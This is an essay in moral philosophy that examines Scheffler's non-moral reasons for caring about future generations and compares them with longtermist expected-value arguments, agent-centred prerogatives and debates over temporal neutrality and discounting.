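Scheffler argues that people alive now depend on future generations, both emotionally and for the value of much of what they do. Dependence can seem to run only the other way, because present people can spoil the earth for later generations, or prevent there from being any, and later generations can do nothing in return. Scheffler draws on John Rawls, who thought that people have a deep tendency to answer in kind. A son whose mother looked after him as a child, for example, wants to look after her when she is old. People who realised how much they relied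 on future generations might feel something similar, though Scheffler doubts that many realise it.

Meijers and Wolters find it unclear how this mutual dependence gives anyone a reason to act. Scheffler presents reciprocity as a non-moral reason, but people who return favours may do so partly because they think they ought to. Another difficulty is that future people contribute to present lives only by existing later, and people alive now help to decide whether they will exist. If humanity dies out, there will be no future contributors to repay. Reciprocity might therefore be a reason to treat successors well if there will be some, but it is hard to see how it could be a reason to ensure that they exist.

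### How the reasons depend on one another

Scheffler admits that the reasons may not be fully separate. Meijers and Wolters suggest that love is fundamental. People take on projects that will outlast them partly because they already care about those who will come later. Without that concern they would have fewer such projects, and therefore less of an interest in humanity's survival and less to reciprocate. Valuation is more independent, since a man who dislikes most of humanity but adores ballet still has a reason to want dancers and audiences after he dies. Greaves classifies love as a special case of valuation, because humanity is one of the things people value. Love can still have the central role, because reasons of interest and reciprocity depend on it.

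If so, Scheffler needs to explain why people are right to love humanity, and Meijers and Wolters are not certain he can do this without appealing to morality. Greaves similarly objects that love and valuation merely describe what people care about. Someone who asks why she should worry about future generations, and is told that she loves humanity, can still ask why she should love it.

One reply relies on Bernard Williams's view that all reasons are internal, meaning that they derive from what a person already cares about. Nyholm, in *Meaning and Anti-Meaning in Life and What Happens After We Die*, reads Scheffler as concerned with internal reasons. If all reasons are internal, a true description of the woman's deepest concerns also shows her what she has reason to do. But Scheffler never explicitly adopts this view, and it would give him little to say to people who do not care whether humanity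 survives.

Scheffler's account of valuing offers a better reply, because on that account valuing something includes believing that it is valuable, and this belief can be true or false. *Conservatisms about the Valuable* (Nebel 2021) states the resulting principle that if people value something worth valuing, they have reason to preserve it. This principle concerns what people have reason to do, so Scheffler is not merely describing them. He still has to assume that humanity is worth valuing, and Greaves can say that this assumption is all a utilitarian needs. On her reading, future generations matter, and decent people love humanity because they recognise this. Scheffler therefore has to show that people's attachment to a thing gives them reasons that its value alone does not.

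### The argument from conservatism

His argument begins with what it takes to value something:

1. Valuing a thing involves being attached to it.
2. Attachment requires acquaintance.
3. Nobody can be acquainted with something that has never existed.
4. So nobody can value what has never existed in the way that people value what exists or once existed.

Valuing something gives a person reasons that concern that particular thing. A woman who treasures a rug that has been in her family for generations has reasons to preserve it that she does not have for equally fine rugs. A painter cannot value a picture she will start in five years the way she values the one on her easel, but she can value her plan for it, because the plan already exists. Everyone who values anything is therefore biased in favour of some existing things. Scheffler calls this bias a conservative disposition.

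People are already attached to humanity, music and science, and these will last until 2300 only if there are people then. For Scheffler, these attachments give people a reason to care about future generations, even though nobody can be attached to a particular person who will be born in 2300. He therefore calls his position "only superficially paradoxical". The acquaintance he requires must be fairly loose, however, since anyone who loves humanity has met only a tiny part of it.

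The disposition is not a political position, and it does not oppose change. Other reasons can outweigh it, and people can often make new things without neglecting old ones. Human beings are also inventive, so a person who wants to preserve humanity wants people to keep inventing things nobody has yet imagined.

Scheffler compares his view with that of the philosopher G. A. Cohen, whose *Rescuing conservatism* (2011) defends a bias towards keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. Suppose you can either gain something worth 5 at no cost or gain something worth 10 by destroying something worth 5. Both options leave the world 5 units better, so a utilitarian is indifferent between them, but Cohen thinks a sane person is not. The utilitarian cares only about the amount of value and treats valuable things as containers for it, whereas Cohen thinks people have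 reason to care about the things themselves.

A consequentialist can try to explain this preference by adjusting the numbers. Sass (2021) points out in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* that an object's historical significance may be part of its value, so a replacement that seems better may be worse. This explains many cases. But Cohen can reply that the figures of 5 and 10 already include the value of each object's history, and ask again whether it would be right to destroy the original.

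Nebel notes that Cohen sees the bias as a response to the value of existing things, regardless of who cares about them, while Scheffler thinks it depends on people's attachments. Scheffler's explanation handles some difficult cases better. Nobody needs to make a chalk drawing on a pavement last for ever, and Nebel suggests this is because people value such drawings partly for being short-lived. People also gladly exchange a pleasant sensation for a more pleasant one, since they are not attached to the particular sensation. The disadvantage of Scheffler's explanation is that a person who stops caring about a thing also loses her special reason to preserve it. He accepts that some reasons do not depend on attachment, but he thinks they are weaker.

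Cohen's example also helps Scheffler answer Greaves. Suppose humanity could die out painlessly and leave the earth to somewhat happier beings. A utilitarian who counts only welfare should welcome this, but someone who loves humanity has a reason to refuse. Greaves is right that a utilitarian can approve of love as a motive and speak of reasons without speaking of duties. She is also right that utilitarians and Scheffler will often support the same policies, but their reasons can differ, and in a case like this one those reasons conflict.

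### Against neutrality

Critics may call the conservative disposition an irrational bias towards the status quo. This charge rests on the ideal of temporal neutrality, which holds that when something happens should not by itself affect how much one cares about it. Scheffler replies that temporal neutrality is impossible for attachments, since one cannot love the friends one will make in ten years just as one loves one's present friends. Someone might conclude that people should have no attachments at all, but this would not support neutrality, because attachments spread evenly across time would then be irrational too.

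Scheffler sees a parallel between two defaults that many philosophers accept. They treat equal concern for everyone's welfare as the default moral attitude, and ask for a special justification when a person cares more about her friends. Similarly, they treat equal concern for all times as the default rational attitude. Scheffler rejects both defaults. Together they lead almost directly to the search for a principle of beneficence that covers future populations, which he admits can look like the perfect cure for temporal parochialism. He would rather have people notice how far into the future their attachments already reach.

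His point about future friends does not refute every kind of neutrality. A couple cannot love the child they hope to have next year as they love the daughter they already have, but they can save as much money for one as for the other. A defender of neutrality can accept that people have a special love for what already exists and still insist that future welfare should count equally when they decide what to do. To answer this, Scheffler has to rely on the case for partiality he had been making since 1982.

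### What the reasons support

The reasons support wanting the chain of generations to continue indefinitely and the people in it to be able to flourish. They do not favour making the population as large as possible or adding up everyone's welfare. Scheffler therefore thinks people can act on these reasons without waiting for philosophers to agree on a population axiology.

Meijers and Wolters suspect that Scheffler has an axiology after all. If people have reasons to keep the chain of generations going that do not depend on attachment, then a world in which humanity flourishes is apparently better than one in which it does not, perhaps regardless of population size. Scheffler could reply that wanting something does not commit anyone to an impersonal ranking of worlds. That reply works well for the reasons that come from attachment, but less well for the others, which are supposed to hold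 whatever people want. Even so, a ranking this simple would leave most of population ethics unresolved. It would not settle whether to prefer a small population that lasts for a million years or a much larger one that lasts half as long.

Meijers and Wolters mainly worry that non-moral reasons are relatively trivial. Ending global poverty might serve the values of people in rich countries, but that reason would matter little compared with how bad and wrong poverty is. They think the same holds for future generations, and that Scheffler's reasons may be most useful as motivation.

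The comparison is convincing if the danger is that future people will lead miserable lives, because those people will exist and suffer. It is less convincing for extinction. If people simply stopped having children, nobody would be left in misery, and philosophers disagree about whether it is a moral failing not to create happy people. Love and valuation may therefore matter much more for extinction than for poverty.

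Scheffler accepts both kinds of reason. In his book, he allows that beneficence, "properly understood", has a role. In *Meaning and Value Across the Generations*, Scheffler (2021) adds that a sense of moral obligation may be too weak or unreliable to get enough people to deal with dangers such as climate change and nuclear proliferation, and that other reasons for caring can partly make up for this.

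Meijers and Wolters also suggest a way to turn Scheffler's non-moral reasons into a duty. Many people think justice requires protecting everyone's ability to pursue their own idea of a good life. If Scheffler is right, people now alive would largely lose that ability without a future for humanity, so they may owe it to one another to protect that future. A company that recklessly risked human extinction would then wrong living teachers and cancer researchers, even if the disaster came only after their deaths. The duty would extend only as far into the future as present lives depend on, which may be no more than a few generations.

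## 2019 to 2026: the dispute with longtermism

Longtermists look much further ahead than the few generations on which present lives may depend. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, define a longtermist roughly as anyone who considers improving the distant future a high moral priority today. Strong longtermists treat it as the most important consideration in many choices. They share Scheffler's concern for the survival of humanity, but they reach it by multiplying the value of a life by the number of people who could live in the future.

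### The expected-value argument

Hilary Greaves gave a short version of the argument in her 2019 review of Scheffler's book. She estimates that there will be 10^16 future people if humanity avoids early extinction, and calls this fairly conservative. Mogensen explained in *What does the future ask of us?* (2019) that Nick Bostrom had reached the same number by assuming that the earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports at least a billion people at any time. That makes 10^18 years of life, or 10^16 lives of a hundred years each.

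Now suppose that something raises the chance of imminent extinction by 0.00001%, or one in ten million. The expected loss is the number of lives at stake multiplied by the change in probability:

10^16 × 10^−7 = 10^9 lives.

Greaves does not state this figure of a billion, but it follows from her numbers. She says such a change would be roughly as bad for welfare as an event that wiped out 10% of the population over the next century, and so would a change that made all future people 0.00001% worse off.

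The calculation treats the absence of a good life as a loss, but many people deny that it is one. Mogensen argues that the stakes stay astronomical even if those people are right. On the view he calls the axiological asymmetry, an extra happy life makes an outcome neither better nor worse, but an extra life not worth living makes it worse. Infantile Tay-Sachs disease, which kills young children, affects about one in 320,000 newborns in the United States. At that rate, 10^16 births would include about 31 billion affected children, and preventing a third of those cases would spare more children than there are people alive today. Someone who accepted the asymmetry would prioritize preventing suffering over preventing extinction.

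Critics also call the argument fanatical because it multiplies tiny probabilities by enormous values. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of their work, Greaves and her fellow philosopher William MacAskill consider this one of the most pressing objections. They answer that rejecting fanaticism also has implausible consequences, and that the probabilities may not be so small.

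### Where Scheffler and longtermists part

Greaves bases the reasons to protect the future on how good or bad it would be, regardless of who is considering it. Scheffler finds them mainly in people's attachments to humanity and to other things they already value. Longtermists care about the welfare of each future person, whereas he cares about the chain of generations and the conditions in which its members will live. Doubling the future population therefore doubles the longtermist's reason to protect it, but it need not double Scheffler's, because a person who loves humanity need not love it twice as much on learning that it will be twice as large.

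The table applies the two approaches to four choices. The longtermist in it adds up everyone's welfare, which not all longtermists do.

| Choice | Longtermist | Scheffler | Basis for Scheffler's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent extinction this century | Strongly in favour | Strongly in favour | Stated |
| A flourishing population ten times larger, for the same length of time | Ten times as good | No preference | Inferred from his denial that his reasons favour the largest possible population |
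| A billion years of flourishing instead of a hundred million | Ten times as good | Prefers the longer future, but by no definite amount | Inferred from his wish for the chain to continue indefinitely |
| Heavy sacrifices now for a tiny cut in extinction risk | Best whenever the expected gain is larger | Opposed to unlimited demands | Objection stated, but he sets no limit |

The inference about population size is fairly safe. Someone who values music wants music to exist in 2300 but need not want ten times as many orchestras. The inference about duration is weaker, because Scheffler's reasons do not all favour the longer future equally. Love of humanity favours it, but a cancer researcher's work seems just as worthwhile whether humanity lasts a hundred million years or a billion. People are calm about the eventual end of the universe, which suggests that the difference would matter little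 to them.

Scheffler also doubts that the utilitarian account can motivate people, since he takes it to rely on moral duty and sympathy for strangers. Greaves replies that it needs neither. Utilitarians claim that the history of the world will be enormously better if future generations exist and flourish, and that everyone has some moral reason to promote the good. Together, these claims give people moral reasons to protect the future, whether or not they are also obliged to. Some utilitarians don't use the notion of obligation at all. Greaves concedes that J. J. C. Smart may have written as if sympathy were the only utilitarian motive, but points out that Mill and most other utilitarians had a more sophisticated view of psychology.

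Her reply corrects Scheffler's description of utilitarians, but it mostly doesn't answer his worry about excessive demands. If a one-in-ten-million cut in extinction risk is worth a billion lives, then people have a reason to pursue it that outweighs almost everything else they might do, and that reason is just as strong if we don't call it a duty.

### The prerogative under astronomical stakes

In 1982, Scheffler responded to the problem of excessive moral demands with the agent-centred prerogative, under which a person may decline a sacrifice unless the gain exceeds some multiple of her own loss. He was thinking about gains of ordinary size. Suppose a woman could cut the risk of extinction by one in a trillion, but only by giving up her life. With 10^16 future people, the expected gain is 10^16 × 10^−12, or 10,000 lives, so she would be obliged to give up her life even if the multiplier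 were 1,000.

Raising the multiplier is a poor remedy. On Bostrom's figures, as Mogensen reports them, cutting extinction risk by just over a millionth of a percentage point is worth more than saving a hundred million lives. A person would be free to refuse to die for that reduction only if she could count her own life for more than a hundred million strangers' lives. Mogensen describes such weights as "beyond obscene", and he repeats the argument in *Moral demands and the far future* (2020). Such weights would also excuse far too much in ordinary cases. If losing a finger is a thousandth as bad for her as dying, a multiplier of a hundred million lets her keep the finger even when losing it would save 100,000 people.

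An absolute cap on required sacrifice would work better. Under a cap, no one would ever be morally required to give up her life, however large the gain, and the multiplier could stay at a sensible level for smaller sacrifices. Scheffler left this possibility open in 1982. But under a cap, a person could also refuse to die when her death was certain to save everyone else. Some people will accept that because they consider such a death heroic rather than morally required.

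But a cap on single sacrifices would not protect a person's projects. Suppose that a free evening is worth a hundred-thousandth of her life to her, and that by working instead she could cut extinction risk by one in a quadrillion (10^−15), for an expected gain of ten lives. With a multiplier of 1,000, she may refuse only if the gain is no more than a hundredth of a life, so she must work. The same is true the next evening, and no single evening's sacrifice comes near the cap. She would gradually lose her piano playing and her friendships, which Scheffler designed the prerogative to protect. The cap would therefore have to limit what she can be morally required to sacrifice over her whole life, whereas his prerogative applies to one act at a time.

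Scheffler could reply that he promised people moral freedom only in favourable conditions. Other philosophers have similarly blamed the demands of utilitarianism on the bad state of the world, especially global poverty. Mogensen answers with an economic model in which nobody is poor relative to anyone else in the same generation. Capital earns 4% per period, humanity has a 0.1% chance of extinction in each period, and a given percentage rise in consumption is equally valuable to rich and poor. Total utility is then highest if each generation saves about 97% of its output. This is because investment keeps paying returns for as long as there are people to enjoy them, not because of any emergency, so better conditions would not remove the demand.

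The figure of 10^16 matters in these calculations only if the ranking of outcomes gives weight to extra lives. Scheffler's 1982 ranking did not settle questions of population, so he could reject that weight. He would then need to explain how to rank outcomes when population varies, because the prerogative depends on a ranking.

### From what is best to what one ought to do

Philosophers have discussed longtermism mostly within a consequentialist framework, as Floris observes in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future* (2026). But people who reject consequentialism can accept that the far future largely determines which option is best and still deny that they ought to choose it, for example because they think it would violate someone's rights or require too great a personal sacrifice. In *The case for strong longtermism* (2021), Greaves and MacAskill try to answer this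 objection with an argument from high stakes. They argue that one ought to choose a near-best option when a great deal of value is at stake, no serious moral constraint stands in the way, and "the personal prerogatives are comparatively minor".

The online essay *In defense of stakes sensitivity* defends this principle as extremely modest, and it is, given those conditions. It does not require the woman to die for a one-in-a-trillion chance. It applies most naturally to a philanthropist who will give away a million dollars anyway and has no strong feelings about where the money goes. Scheffler's prerogative would not excuse him from choosing the best cause, since he gives up almost nothing by doing so. A donor who has spent twenty years building a hospice would have more to lose, and the prerogative might let her go on funding it.

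Greaves and MacAskill had put the point more boldly in 2019, suggesting that prerogatives and constraints tend to become insignificant when the stakes are high. In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen rejects that version with an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Jones is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station, receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him now would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match with an hour left to play. Many people think one ought to rescue him however many viewers there are, even though, if each viewer's enjoyment has some value, a large enough audience can make the total as high as one likes.

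Mogensen argues that people may be right to rescue Jones even if letting the broadcast continue is the better outcome. He reasons that it is better to spare many people a slightly milder pain than to spare one person a severe one, and better again to spare many more people something milder still. Enough such steps lead from Jones's agony to the viewers' annoyance, so if "better than" carries over from step to step, letting the broadcast continue is better. But in his view "ought to be chosen over" need not carry over in this way, so the same steps do not show that people ought to let it continue.

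Never getting to live is a much greater loss than missing a football match, if it is a loss at all. The comparison therefore depends on considering each possible person's prospects separately. A project that cuts extinction risk by one in a trillion gives each of them only a minute chance of a good life, and one might refuse to add these chances together and weigh the total against a present person's certain death. But the same refusal would also count against ordinary safety measures. A measure that gives each of a billion people a one-in-a-million chance of escaping death will save about a thousand, and it would be hard to justify forgoing it to save one identified person.

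Mogensen's other objection relies on the non-identity problem. Actions that affect the distant future also change who will be born. If people today neglect the future, those who live in it may have worse lives than others would have had in their place, but without that neglect they would not have been born. As long as their lives are worth living, it is hard to say that anyone has wronged them. Mogensen thinks longtermists could therefore be right about which outcomes are best and wrong about what people ought to do. Scheffler's reasons avoid this difficulty because a person can grieve over humanity's decline without identifying anyone it has harmed.

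### Partiality towards the future

Discussions of partiality usually assume that it favours people alive now. Mogensen (2022), in *The only ethical argument for positive δ?*, considers whether partiality could justify giving less weight to later generations, as people give less weight to distant relatives. Riedener, in *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, doubts that this would be enough, because partiality cannot make future people matter less than unrelated strangers do today, and a quadrillion strangers would still outweigh nearly everything.

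Riedener argues that a life devoted to people in the very distant future would be less authentic and less meaningful, though he does not think distance in time matters in itself. If the universe froze tonight for a thousand years without anyone noticing, you would have no less reason to buy your partner a birthday present today. He considers it inauthentic to promote something whose value one cannot appreciate, and people in a million years may enjoy kinds of art and friendship that nobody today could understand. To explain meaning, he compares a sperm donor with the woman who raises the resulting child. The mother's care gives her daughter's good life its character, so that good life adds more meaning to the mother's life than to the donor's. People alive today are even further removed from the good lives of their distant descendants than the donor is from the daughter's.

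He acknowledges that no fixed discount captures this thought, since a large enough population would overwhelm it, just as it overwhelms Scheffler's multiplier. He thinks numbers sometimes stop mattering. On his view, morality cannot require people to orient their whole lives around goods they can neither appreciate nor directly shape, although they should probably do much more for the far future than they do now. Judging whole lives in this way also fits the case of the woman who was losing her evenings one by one.

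Scheffler shares Riedener's suspicion of moral demands that alienate people from what they care about, but he thinks people's existing attachments give them reasons to care about the future. People already love humanity and music, and they can want these to last without imagining strange future pleasures. Riedener similarly accepts that people may authentically value the long-term flourishing of the species, apart from the total welfare it contains. But he thinks this value could not dominate all nearer concerns, because the sheer number of future people was what made the future seem so important. Scheffler's reasons are likewise strong but do not override every other concern.

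Scheffler's reasons for caring about future generations may also weaken with distance in time. If life in a million years contains nothing that people now would recognise as music or friendship, their attachment to these things gives them little reason to protect it. Scheffler could reply that anyone who loves humanity wants it to go on inventing new things. Riedener would find this reply inadequate, since he thinks it inauthentic to promote an unfamiliar art simply because it is art. Scheffler's case is therefore most convincing for the next few centuries, while the longtermist's reasons are just as strong for life in a million years.

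Both *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982) and *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018) start from the fact that people care about particular things from their own points of view. In the earlier book, this fact limits what morality can demand. An impersonal ranking determines what is best, but the prerogative permits people not to promote it. In the later book, what people care about is the main source of their reasons to protect the future, and Scheffler no longer thinks they need a ranking to recognise those reasons.

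The two positions fit together well in some cases. A woman who plants a forest for people not yet born may know that the money would do more good spent on malaria nets. Her love of forests gives her a reason to plant, and the prerogative may permit her to act on it. Partiality then protects a future-directed project against the claims of people alive now. The positions differ on someone who does not care what happens after he dies. The hybrid theory of 1982, combined with a ranking that counts future lives, would still require a lot of him. The four reasons of 2018 apply much less to him, except for those that do not depend on attachment, which Scheffler considers weaker.

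### *One Life to Lead* and the problem of trade-offs

Scheffler developed his views about time and attachment in *One Life to Lead* (2025), a book about what it is to lead a human life. His main opponent is Derek Parfit, who thought it irrational to prefer two hours of pain yesterday to one hour tomorrow. Thomas Nagel, reviewing the book for the London Review of Books in 2026, reports Scheffler's answer that different attitudes are appropriate because people can act to prevent or prepare for future pain but can do nothing about past pain. Scheffler also insists that special concern for one's friends and family "is not a form of bias", because it is part of valuing those relationships. Martin (2026), in *All in good time*, suggests there are more fundamental reasons to reject Parfit's neutrality than those based on relationships.

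None of this directly threatens longtermism. A longtermist compares benefits in 2100 with benefits in 2300, and both dates are in the future. Someone can be glad that her own pain is over and still think a stranger's pain matters equally in either year. Nagel also wished Scheffler had written more about the form and scope of the impartial morality he considers compatible with strong attachments. The dispute with longtermism depends largely on that question.

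The economist Tyler Cowen makes a related objection in Marginal Revolution's *One Life to Lead, and Scheffler’s stance on time neutrality* (2025). Cowen argues that Scheffler must somehow weigh costs and benefits at different times, so he ought to name a discount rate, the percentage by which a benefit counts for less with each year of delay. At 3%, a benefit a century away would count for about a nineteenth of the same benefit now. Cowen suspects that the arguments for any such rate would be weaker than those for time neutrality, which he considers indispensable for a society's collective choices.

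Scheffler need not accept that attachments set a rate for trading one person's interests against another's. A mother can put her own child before a neighbour's without such a rate and still tell when the neighbour's child has the more urgent need. But a government with a fixed budget may have to choose between cutting the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point and lifting the next two generations out of poverty. Scheffler's reasons support both aims and count against gambling with human survival for slightly higher consumption now, but they do not determine how to divide the money. Longtermists have a method for doing so, although its results depend on guesses about how many people will live in the future and on a disputed population axiology.

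Meijers and Wolters count it as a virtue of Scheffler's reasons that the puzzles of population ethics do not affect them. They argue that these reasons give people a "second line of defence" against indifference to future generations, even if nobody ever solves the puzzles. This is a real gain when the puzzles make no difference to the choice, as in trying to prevent a nuclear war. But policies on family size or on settling other planets affect how many people will live, and there Scheffler's reasons give little guidance. Scheffler rightly does not offer them as a complete ethics of future generations, since he leaves a role for beneficence. But beneficence then has to settle the choices about numbers, which requires a population axiology.
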